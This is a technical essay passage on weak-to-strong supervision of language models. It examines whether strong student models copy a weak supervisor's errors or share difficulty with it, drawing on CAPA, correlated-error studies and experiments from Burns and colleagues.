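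*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a refinement, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), for multiple-choice questions. It uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

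where the sum runs over the options o. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and a question has k options, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA then combines the two in the same ratio as κ. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, but CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA also treats two models as close when one gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and the other 0.51. The two measures are identical on two-answer items with all-or-nothing predictions.

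CAPA does not account for difficulty either. If both models in the worked example reported probabilities that matched their true error rates, CAPA would also be 0.31. Its expected agreement also assumes that each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. When one wrong option is especially tempting, CAPA rises even if the models have never influenced each other.

### How much do real solvers overlap?

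People who answer separately still fail on some of the same pictures, and their answers show how high κ can go without copying. Athreya and Malladi analysed 80 images from an earlier experiment in which ten people named objects from their silhouettes. The average κ between two people was 0.49, and individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

But difficulty depends partly on who or what is solving the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection, using silhouettes, line drawings and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The classifiers were even more consistent with each other than the people were, but κ between classifiers and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed images. In this respect, a weak supervisor and a strong student are more like two classifiers than like a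 classifier and a person.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison for language models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on a set of four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

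A student that chose its supervisor's wrong option 60% of the time on four-option questions would agree with it no more often than the average pair in the first set. One attractive wrong option per question could produce that level of agreement without any copying, so shared wrong answers don't necessarily reveal copying.

Kim and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict matching errors. In the four-option set, sharing a developer raised the predicted match rate by only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their regression predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time. Among the 349 models, sharing a developer or a base architecture had larger effects (7 and 8 points).

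Some pairs in these collections probably involve copying. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Shared difficulty is unlikely to explain such a close match, and an undisclosed common origin seems more plausible. The averages are therefore a rough guide to how much unrelated models' errors overlap, and may be somewhat too high.

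In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied numerical estimates, whose errors have a direction as well as a size. They gave 15 openly available models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of +1.

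When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors varied independently around an average, but that average accounted for about 91% of the variation in error. These average errors correlated at 0.83 between different models. Very large and very small quantities inflated that figure, and all the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After adjusting for both, Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

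These models tended to be wrong in the same direction, as if they had learned the same misconceptions. Shared difficulty in the ordinary sense would not explain this, because on a question that was merely hard, one model's answer might be too high and another's too low, and their errors would not correlate. A student and supervisor with the same misconceptions could give the same unusual wrong answer even if the student had not learned it from the supervisor.

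### Measuring difficulty

Subtracting the effect of difficulty requires a measure of it, and the available measures all have drawbacks. Burns and colleagues rated items by the smallest model that can answer them. This is a sensible way to select easy training items, but it works poorly for explaining the supervisor's errors because the supervisor is itself one of the small models. An item that the supervisor fails will usually be rated too hard for models of its size, so among items with the same rating, the supervisor will be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, leaving few items of one kind to compare with the other.

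The appendix of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* checks whether question difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes. It rates each question by the share of models that answer it correctly, then groups the questions by difficulty. Average similarity is about the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. The paper concludes that difficulty is not a significant confounder of the trend.

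That conclusion concerns only the trend with capability, not the overlap itself. If difficulty alone produced the overlap, CAPA should be close to zero among questions that are all equally hard for each model and have no especially tempting wrong options. The appendix does not test this prediction.

Any difficulty rating built from models' failures is also partly circular. A question that most models fail gets a high rating, even if they fail it because they learned the same falsehood or trained on each other's answers. Controlling for the rating can therefore remove the effects of copying along with those of difficulty. The problem is worst when the rating relies on few models. If it counts only failures by the supervisor and the student, grouping questions by rating puts those both models got right in one group, those both got wrong in another, and those exactly one got wrong in a third,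 so the grouping itself determines how much their errors overlap within each group.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used a control of this kind. They had people rate how far chatbots' answers to 62 questions departed from a reference answer. For eight of the chatbots, these ratings correlated at 0.90 on average across questions, and at 0.84 after controlling for each question's mean rating. They concluded that question difficulty doesn't fully explain the similarity. But the mean was calculated from ratings of the chatbots' own answers, and an answer can depart from the reference without being wrong. The small drop in correlation is therefore weak evidence of how much of the overlap in errors is due to difficulty.

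Measuring difficulty by human results avoids the circularity. Chess websites, for example, rate puzzles much as they rate players. A puzzle's rating rises when someone fails to solve it and falls when someone succeeds. These ratings don't depend on language models' errors, but they may miss what is hard specifically for a model. In the silhouette test, the correlation between a model's success on an image and the share of people who named it correctly was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than the people.

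Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, a solver with ability a answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The model assumes that different solvers' errors on an item are independent given a and d, so it is a version of the null model with a single scale of difficulty. If a student and its supervisor share more errors than the fitted model predicts, the cause could be copying, or it could be a subject on which both are unusually weak. Estimating difficulty from models that never trained on the supervisor's labels helps, although models with the same pretraining data may still share weaknesses caused by gaps in that data.

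An imprecise difficulty rating causes the opposite problem, because it removes too little of the covariance. Suppose we sort the items in the worked example into easy and hard but put a fifth of each kind in the wrong group. Almost two-thirds of the original covariance then remains within the groups. Among the items we called hard, κ is 0.17. Among those we called easy, it is 0.33, slightly higher than before sorting. Anyone who trusted the sorting would see signs of copying in both groups, although no model copied another.

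### Shared data and wrong answer keys

Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know why their models made similar errors, but they suggest that the models may have learned from similar text, the questions may have misleading features, or some official answers may be wrong. The null model's covariance includes all three effects because its formula does not depend on why an item is hard. All three can count as shared difficulty for a weakly supervised student, but they need different remedies. For example, a larger model trained on the same text may repeat a common falsehood that better data would correct.

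There is some evidence that training data matters more than architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers. CAPA between them was 0.01 to 0.04 before instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and 0.06 to 0.17 after it. The paper suggests that developers may have used similar instruction data. Such data often includes text written by other models, so part of this similarity may itself be indirect copying.

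Errors in the answer key create overlap in measured errors, because when two models both answer a miskeyed item correctly, the scorer marks both wrong. Suppose two models each truly err on 5% of yes-or-no items, independently of each other, and the key is wrong on a random 5%. Each model's measured error rate is then 9.5%, half of those errors are shared, and κ is 0.45. With the same key, two models that truly err on 30% of items would have a κ of only 0.03, because their genuine errors far outnumber the errors in the key.

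Wrong answer keys could therefore make mistakes look more alike as models improve, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the items in their answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Even with a perfect key, mistakes can become more alike if improvement removes the errors peculiar to each model and leaves the ones they share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes separately written programs more reliable but may make them less diverse.

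## Which comparisons can separate copying from shared difficulty?

An experiment that separates copying from shared difficulty must change the labels while keeping the model and the test items fixed. Difficulty then stays the same, so apart from chance, any error that appears or disappears is caused by the labels. The simplest version compares a student with its strong ceiling, which can already be done roughly with published results. Stronger versions give the same student a different supervisor or correct the supervisor's wrong labels. Nobody appears to have run these stronger versions in full on the errors of a real weak model.

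### Excess error over the ceiling

Take the rough figures from the LessWrong argument, scale them to 1,000 yes-or-no items, and add an invented strong ceiling:

| Items | Number | Student wrong | Ceiling wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong | 400 | 280 | 180 | 100 |
| Supervisor right | 600 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 228 | 112 |

The supervisor scores 60%, the student 66% and the ceiling 77.2%, so PGR is about 0.35.

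Excess error is the student's error rate on a set of items minus the ceiling's error rate on the same items. On the items the supervisor got wrong, it is 70% − 45%, or 25 percentage points. This excess equals a net 100 of the 280 shared errors, or 10% of the whole test.

The subtraction removes any difficulty that affects both runs equally, provided the ceiling model was trained on the same items for the same number of steps. The remainder is the net effect of the weak labels, whether through copying or missing examples.

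PGR can't measure excess error because it depends only on total errors. If 220 of the ceiling's 228 errors, instead of 180, were on items the supervisor mislabeled, PGR would still be 0.35, but the excess error on those items would drop from 100 to 60.

In this example, nearly all of the excess falls on items the supervisor got wrong, but this is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Any handicap in training adds errors mostly on items near the limit of a student's ability, and the supervisor's errors include many such items. One way to check is to train another copy of the model on correct labels, reducing the number of examples until it also misses 340 items. If about 280 of those are among the 400 items the supervisor got wrong, the concentration is not evidence of copying.

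Totals also hide which items are involved. The student could fail where the ceiling succeeds on as few as 100 of the 400 items, if the student also misses everything the ceiling misses. It could do so on as many as 220. The two models make 460 errors on 400 items, so they must share at least 60, which leaves up to 220 that only the student makes. Deciding between these possibilities requires each model's answer to each item. Suppose those answers show the following:

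| On the supervisor's 400 errors | Ceiling wrong | Ceiling right |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrong | 140 | 140 |
| Student right | 40 | 80 |

The 140 items in the top right are the candidates for copying, because the model answers them correctly when trained on correct labels (the ceiling), but the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer. Some of these errors will be accidents of a particular training run, and the 40 items that only the ceiling got wrong indicate how common such accidents may be.

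### An item-by-item comparison

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports this kind of comparison for its 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Each student trained for three passes over about 5,000 weakly labelled items. The paper then sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and a strong ceiling had answered them correctly, and measured how often the student was right in each group:

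| Supervisor | Ceiling | Share of test items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

The shares follow from the paper's average accuracies. Supervisors averaged 79.2%, ceiling models 86.3%, and students 82.5%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. The supervisor, the ceiling model, or both were right on 89.2% of items.

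The ceiling models missed about half of the items the supervisors missed, but only 4% of the items the supervisors got right. No ceiling model had seen a weak label, so these figures give an idea of how much difficulty the models share without copying. However, each ceiling model trained on the same half of the data as its supervisor, which may have made their errors slightly more alike.

Copying should show in the second row. Students were wrong on 28% of those items, which is a little under 3% of the whole test. They were also wrong on 88% of the items that both the supervisor and the ceiling missed, which is about 9.5% of the test. So roughly three-quarters of the errors that students shared with their supervisors were on items the ceiling missed too. This is only an estimate, because the paper averages the accuracies in each group over tasks of different difficulty. These students were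 also trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues found to reduce agreement with supervisors' errors, so naive training might leave more errors in the second row.

The paper uses the four groups for a different purpose, which is to find where students' gains come from. It credits correct answers in the second row to knowledge the strong model already had, and correct answers in the third row to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The third row suggests that students followed their labels. When the ceiling was wrong, students were right 42% of the time if the supervisor was right and 12% of the time if it was not. But items that a weak model can answer are probably easier, even among those the ceiling missed, so difficulty could also explain part of this gap.

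The training items provide clearer evidence. The supervisor and the ceiling had trained on the other half of the data, so the student's training items were as new to them as the test items were. On training items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, students were correct 56% of the time, compared with 72% on the matching test items. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this 16-point gap, because both groups of items were selected in the same way. The obvious difference is that the students had trained on wrong labels for the first group. This kind of copying is memorisation, though, and does not lower accuracy on new items.

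The paper also tests whether a student's similarity to its supervisor before training predicts its gain in accuracy. Across tasks and pairs, the correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and the student's gain over its starting accuracy was −0.85, so students less similar to their supervisors tended to gain more. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation.

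This result fits both explanations. When a supervisor fails on the same items as the untrained student, its correct labels mostly cover things the student already knew, so the student has little to gain from them, whether or not it also copies the wrong labels. The paper also left out three weaker supervisors after finding that their labels lowered students' accuracy on some tasks. That was reasonable for a study of gains, but those runs would have been the most useful for studying copying.

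### Exchanging the supervisor

A second supervisor provides a comparison that doesn't depend on the ceiling. Suppose supervisors A and B are equally accurate but make partly different mistakes. Train one copy of the strong model on A's labels and another on B's, using the same training items, and compare the two students on test items that only one supervisor got wrong. To continue the example:

| Items | Number | A's student wrong | B's student wrong | Ceiling wrong |
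|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both supervisors wrong | 250 | 205 | 205 | 145 |
| Only A wrong | 150 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Only B wrong | 150 | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Neither wrong | 450 | 20 | 20 | 13 |

On the 150 items that only supervisor A got wrong, A's student makes 75 errors and B's student makes 40. The items and the pretrained model are the same for both students, so if difficulty alone caused the errors, the two counts would be equal. The 35 extra errors can therefore be attributed to the difference in supervisors.

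The supervisors' equal accuracy matters because a better supervisor might produce a student that is better at everything. Comparing the students on both sets of 150 items also helps, because if B's student were the better model, it would make fewer errors on both. Instead, each student does worse on its own supervisor's mistakes.

This design cannot detect copying on items both supervisors got wrong. In the example, 60 of the 100 excess errors are on those 250 items. This limitation could be serious in practice, because Kim and colleagues found that separate language models often choose the same wrong option. The exchange also cannot distinguish copying from missing examples, since both kinds of error change with the supervisor.

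Tasks with many possible answers would help separate copying from shared difficulty. In chess, the experimenter could count how often supervisor A's student plays the wrong move that A recommends, and how often supervisor B's student plays it in the same position. A student that errs because it lacks good examples wouldn't be especially likely to play A's move over other plausible mistakes.

The second supervisor can be the same model fine-tuned on different data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that fine-tuning on the other half of the training data, still with correct labels, changed about 10 or 11% of a model's predictions. Two supervisors trained this way should be almost equally accurate, and on 1,000 items each would make roughly 50 errors that the other did not. Fifty errors is a small sample, but a test set of 5,000 items would give about 250 for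 each supervisor.

The paper trained each of its three strong models under each of four supervisors, so its predictions could be sorted into a table like the one above, but it analyses each pair separately. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. However, they constructed the errors themselves and reported PGR and overall agreement.

### Repairing the labels

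The most informative comparison uses a single supervisor and edits its labels. Correcting every wrong label in the student's training set gives the strong ceiling. Removing the wrong labels without replacing them should show whether the student was learning from those labels or only lacked correct ones.

But deleting wrong labels one by one can mislead in both directions. For example, the film-review supervisor follows a false rule that "not" means unfavourable. Once its wrong labels are deleted, almost all the remaining reviews with "not" really are unfavourable, so the student can still learn the false rule from correctly labelled examples and repeat the supervisor's errors.

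If the supervisor is guessing, deleting its wrong labels adds information that the original labels lacked. Suppose its labels on ironic reviews are close to random. Deleting the wrong half leaves only labels that are correct by chance, and the student can learn irony from those, although it could not have learned it from the full set.

A cleaner test removes every item of the difficult kind, including those the supervisor labeled correctly. For film reviews, this could mean removing all reviews that contain "not" or all ironic ones. If nobody knows which kinds are difficult, the experimenter could train several supervisors on different parts of the data and remove the items that most of them get wrong.

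Suppose this gives the following results for the running example:

| Labels on the student's training set | Student's errors on the supervisor's 400 mistakes |
|---|---|
| Weak labels, unchanged | 280 |
| Coin-flip labels on troublesome kinds of item | 230 |
| Troublesome kinds of item removed | 215 |
| Correct labels on a random subset of the same size | 185 |
| Correct labels on everything | 180 |

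Removing the troublesome items from the training set eliminates 65 errors, which the student must have been learning from its labels. Training instead on a random subset of the same size, with correct labels, eliminates another 30. Nearly all the labels in both sets are correct, and the main difference is that only the random subset contains the hard kinds of item, so those 30 errors come from missing examples of them. Five more come from having fewer examples of any kind, and 180 remain even with correct labels.

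The coin-flip run keeps every question in the training set but leaves no pattern in the labels. It removes 50 errors, which confirms that the pattern was causing some of them. It does slightly worse than removing questions because random labels also do some damage.

When weak labels are probabilities, correcting a label can also change its confidence. If a supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8, replacing that with certainty in the right answer also raises the top probability from 0.8 to 1. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 instead changes only which answer is rated most likely.

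No experiment seems to have run this whole series with a real supervisor's errors, but several have tried something close to removal. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5 to 20% of items in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70 to 80%, even though the supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy. One possible reason is that a confidence filter also discards hard examples, and this loss outweighs the benefit once there are fewer wrong labels to remove. But the filter also discards at least 80% of the training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing hard examples from the effect of having less data. The filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, described earlier, also favoured easy items yet did nearly as well as correct labels, which suggests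 that losing hard examples did little harm in that setting.

How much removing items lowers the student's accuracy should depend on what the remaining items contain. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide the clues in an item into easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the student can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. The supervisor's labels are unreliable on items that have only a hard pattern. When an item has both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from that label. For example, an ironic review that ends with "I want my money back" would have both, because the supervisor can label it from the last sentence and the student can use that label to learn something about irony.

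In Shin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, students trained on very few such overlapping items struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes did worse even on easy ones. As the share of overlapping items grew, students' accuracy approached that of the same model trained on correct labels. On real datasets, weak-to-strong gains also tended to track estimated overlap. If this account is right, removing items with only hard patterns should lower students' accuracy only slightly, as long as enough overlapping items remain.

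### Do students need correct labels on hard items?

Experiments that train models only on easy, correctly labeled items directly measure the effect of leaving out hard ones. These models have no wrong labels to copy, so if they do worse than models trained on hard items, the difference comes from the choice of examples.

Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1,300, using 50,000 puzzles in most cases. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, often up to ratings of 1,500 or more, but they did not improve on the hardest puzzles, rated 2,000 and above.

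On language tasks, hard examples helped only models that could learn from them. As Burns and colleagues raised the difficulty cutoff, small models' accuracy rose and then fell, generally once the added items were too hard for the model to fit. In a preliminary test, they also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, and trained students on the easiest 30% or 50%. Students' accuracy on hard items then rose more steeply with model size than in the weak-to-strong runs. Burns and colleagues warn that noisy ratings may have let harder questions into the easy set, which would inflate the results.

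The most optimistic evidence comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested openly available models of up to about 70 billion parameters on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In the mathematics set, for example, easy problems took two or three steps to solve and hard ones took six to eleven. They scored each model on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training, and calculated

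(accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

Models trained without hard examples usually got between 70% and 100% of the improvement that training could provide. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. That fits with one of their training methods, which just places eight or ten worked examples in the model's prompt, probably too few to teach it much science.

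Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be better to train on than hard data when the hard data has more label errors. In weak supervision, the wrong labels tend to be on hard items, so a student may do better without those items than by learning from wrong labels on them.

Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. They sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on groups of neighbouring difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. Sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before. These results held broadly for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

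Different measures of difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found to be only weakly related to what language models find hard. Because a weak supervisor is itself a language model, ratings from models are probably a better guide to where its labels are wrong. But Hase and colleagues also got good results with a measure based on a model's own errors, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues also used small training sets. A tenth of their smallest dataset is about 76 questions, and a tenth of their largest is about 1,200. Fine-tuning on so few examples could hurt performance even if fine-tuning on a larger set of the same difficulty would not.

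The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on 802 easier problems improved on harder ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, which fits the model to given answers. A form of reinforcement learning worked best. Naive weak-to-strong training is plain supervised fine-tuning, so its students may depend more on hard examples than students trained in other ways.

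A small number of hard examples can make up for much of the shortage. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that must use specified technical terms. Training only on easy examples gave a term accuracy of 78.7%, and training on the same number of hard ones gave 89.9%. Training on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of that gain. If this holds for other tasks, correct labels on a modest sample of hard items could remove most of the errors caused by missing examples, which would make the remaining errors easier to attribute to copying or shared difficulty.

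These results make it a serious possibility that missing examples cause some of a weakly supervised student's mistakes in chess. The effect is probably smaller on question answering, where a large pretrained model often knows the answer already, but it varies too much to ignore. Comparing a student only with its ceiling can't rule it out.

### Repeating the runs

All of these comparisons need repeated runs to measure how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Ideally, the experimenter trains several students on the same weak labels and several ceilings on the same correct labels, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. For each test item, let a be the share of students that get it wrong and c the share of ceilings that do. The excess error is the average of a − c over the items the supervisor gets wrong, and the spread between runs shows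 how precise it is.

Repeated runs matter even more for finding the individual items a student copied. In the worked example, the first ceiling was right on 220 of the supervisor's 400 errors, and the student missed 140 of those 220. Some of the ceiling's correct answers were luck. Suppose a second ceiling also misses 180 of the 400 items but shares only 140 of those misses with the first. It then misses 40 of the 220 items that the first ceiling got right, even though it wasn't trained on weak labels. The student's 140 misses should be compared with those 40, and the difference is again 100.

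The same correction could change how we interpret the results in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The paper points out that because about 10 or 11% of predictions change with a different training half, chance could explain why students were right on 12% of the items that both the supervisor and the ceiling missed. Chance could also explain some of the students' errors on items that the supervisor missed and the ceiling got right. If the two runs are equally accurate, about 5% of all items change from right to wrong. This group makes up only 10% of the test, so if half of those changes fell in it, a second ceiling would be wrong on about 25% of the group, compared with 28% for the students.

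So the test results in that paper are weak evidence that students copied something from the labels and applied it to new items. The rate of chance changes may be lower for the strong models alone, but the paper doesn't report that rate separately. The 16-point gap between training and test items is stronger evidence of copying, because chance should affect both sets of items about equally.

Five students and five ceilings would be enough to identify the clearest cases. Suppose the labels make no difference to an item, so that students and ceilings have the same probability p of getting it wrong. The probability that all five students fail and all five ceilings succeed is then p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is never more than about 1 in 1,000. We would therefore expect chance alone to produce fewer than one such item among the supervisor's 400 errors. If there were 50, nearly all of them would be effects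 of the weak labels. Training five more students with the troublesome kinds of item removed from their data would then show how many of the 50 were copied and how many came from missing examples.

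## What happens when the supervisor's errors change but its accuracy does not?

With the same number of wrong labels, a student can far outperform its labels or barely improve on them, depending on which ones are wrong. Burns and colleagues showed this with artificial labels in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They kept the strong model, the training items and the share of wrong labels fixed, and changed only which labels were wrong. Any change in the results beyond chance must therefore come from the labels, whether through copying or missing examples.

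In the linear setting of Li and Cai, let A be the ceiling's mean squared error and E the supervisor's. If the space of possible errors has enough dimensions, the student's error can lie anywhere from A to A + E. When A is smaller than E, these two numbers therefore don't determine whether the student will beat its supervisor.

### Predictable errors and random errors

The first experiment made the supervisor's errors as easy to learn as possible. Burns and colleagues ran SciQ, a set of science exam questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a list of numbers (features) for each item. The supervisors and student were linear probes, which classify items using a weighted sum of these features. Each supervisor used only the first k features, while the student used all of them and could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra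 features a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items with correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

Students trained on these labels gained little over their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on many more test items than the supervisors got right. They did not agree on every item, probably because the training data was limited and the training method slightly penalised large weights.

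High agreement alone would not show copying, for the reasons given earlier. Burns and colleagues also trained students on correct labels after flipping some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. These students became substantially more accurate than their labels and did much better than students trained on the supervisor's labels. Shared difficulty can't explain that gap. A shortage of correctly labelled hard items in the supervisor's labels might explain part of it, since random flips leave many such items correct. But the supervisor's own rule fits its labels perfectly and the student could learn that rule, so copying is the more likely explanation.

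In a third version, Burns and colleagues took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and randomly flipped different fractions of them. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because the student learned the predictable errors but not the random ones.

This result makes PGR harder to interpret. Suppose a supervisor is right on 75% of items, and flipping a fifth of its labels at random reduces their accuracy to 65%. If the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR measured from the flipped labels is 0.4, yet the student may be repeating every mistake the supervisor made before the flips. If a real supervisor's errors are partly random, a student could recover some of the gap without correcting any of the systematic ones.

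### The most common label

The LessWrong argument about noisy labels relied on the same distinction. A classifier trained on inconsistent labels learns roughly how often each label occurs for each kind of item, but its accuracy depends only on its top answer. If a fifth of handwritten 1s are labeled 7, the classifier should give 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, and still answer 1. Its accuracy on 1s should hardly change until 7 becomes the more common label, and then collapse.

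Suppose there are K possible labels, each label is wrong with probability p, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The correct label then has a frequency of 1 − p and each wrong one a frequency of p/(K − 1), so the correct label is the most common as long as

p < (K − 1)/K

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 90% for ten digits. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows.

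The disputed experiment comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added images with random labels to a set of correctly labelled images of digits. With 100 random labels for every clean one, only 11 of every 101 labels were correct, including those correct by chance. A network trained on this data still recognised 91% of test digits.

The twenty-to-one result described earlier comes from their second experiment, which made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy dropped when the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one. One LessWrong commenter read the plotted accuracy at that point as about 50%, the level a tie between two labels should produce.

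The optimist in that argument objected that accuracy declines even while the correct label is still the most common, although under the top-answer account it should stay flat. Limited data probably explains the decline. Rolnick and colleagues found that reaching 90% accuracy on digits required about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

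But, as noted in the objection on LessWrong, they never made a wrong label more common than the correct one. Their noise also depended only on which digit an image showed. The invented cases below show how much it matters where the errors fall. In each case, the supervisor is 80% accurate. The student has unlimited data, can recognise the kind of item in question, and would make no errors if trained on correct labels.

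| Where the wrong labels fall | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| On a random 20% of all items | 100% |
| On every item of a kind that makes up 20% of the data | 80% |
| On 80% of the items of a kind that makes up 25% of the data | 75% |

In the last case, the student does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor usually mislabels this kind of item, so the student, which answers with the most common label, always mislabels it.

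### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues next returned to their language tasks. For each dataset, they compared the real supervisor's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made each artificial set by flipping correct labels on one of these groups of items:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
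- the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the items that the strong ceiling got right with the most confidence

They report that generalization "can vary wildly" between these sets. On three of the datasets, they also tracked how often students agreed with their labels during training. With the real supervisor's labels, students often generalized well at first and later learned the supervisor's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. This suggests that a small language model's errors are harder to learn than a rule about prompt length, but easier than random noise.

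To reproduce a label flipped because of prompt length, the student has to work out the correct answer to a new item and then give the opposite. But it could apply the film-review supervisor's rule that "not" means unfavourable without understanding the review. Natural errors may often be reproducible without understanding in the same way.

In the last two sets, the wrong labels fall at opposite ends of the ceiling's confidence. When they are on items the ceiling is unsure about, the student might fail on those items anyway, so its agreement with the wrong labels is hard to interpret. When they are on items the ceiling confidently gets right, shared difficulty predicts almost no errors, so nearly every error the student makes on those items must come from the labels. This makes the second of these two sets a much cleaner test for copying. Burns and colleagues include both sets in their comparison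 but do not discuss them separately.

A simple calculation shows how different the outcomes could be. Suppose the student judges each item by a single score between −1 (certainly no) and 1 (certainly yes). The score always has the correct sign, and all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally common. Training sets only the weight on this score. A positive weight makes every answer right, and a negative weight makes every answer wrong. Each correct label pulls the weight up in proportion to the strength of the score, and each wrong label pulls it down in the same way. With labels that are 65% accurate, the average pulls at the start of training are:

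| Wrong labels on | Pull from correct labels | Pull from wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest 35% of scores | +0.439 | −0.061 | +0.378 |
| A random 35% | +0.325 | −0.175 | +0.150 |
| The strongest 35% of scores | +0.211 | −0.289 | −0.078 |

The student ends up right on every item in the first two cases and wrong on every item in the third. A real student has many more features and could learn to reverse only its most confident answers, so it would probably not fail so completely. The first row is still relevant to real supervisors, whose errors tend to fall on harder items. Wrong labels on these items may do less damage than the same number of random errors, because they conflict less with what the student already knows.

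### Writing the label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the student could imitate the supervisor's labels just by repeating a word from the prompt. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" when that was the supervisor's answer.

| | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
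|---|---|---|
| Naive training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With a 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 0.002 would be a gain of less than a tenth of a point. The confidence loss, which adds a reward for the student's own confident answers, still produced some generalization on several tasks, but little on most.

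This is the most direct evidence in the appendix that imitation can replace what a student would otherwise have learned. The questions and the supervisor's answers stayed the same, and only the ease of predicting those answers changed. However, the added sentence was also in the test prompts, so a student could repeat the supervisor's mistakes without learning when it makes them. Testing the same students without it would show whether they had also learned the task.

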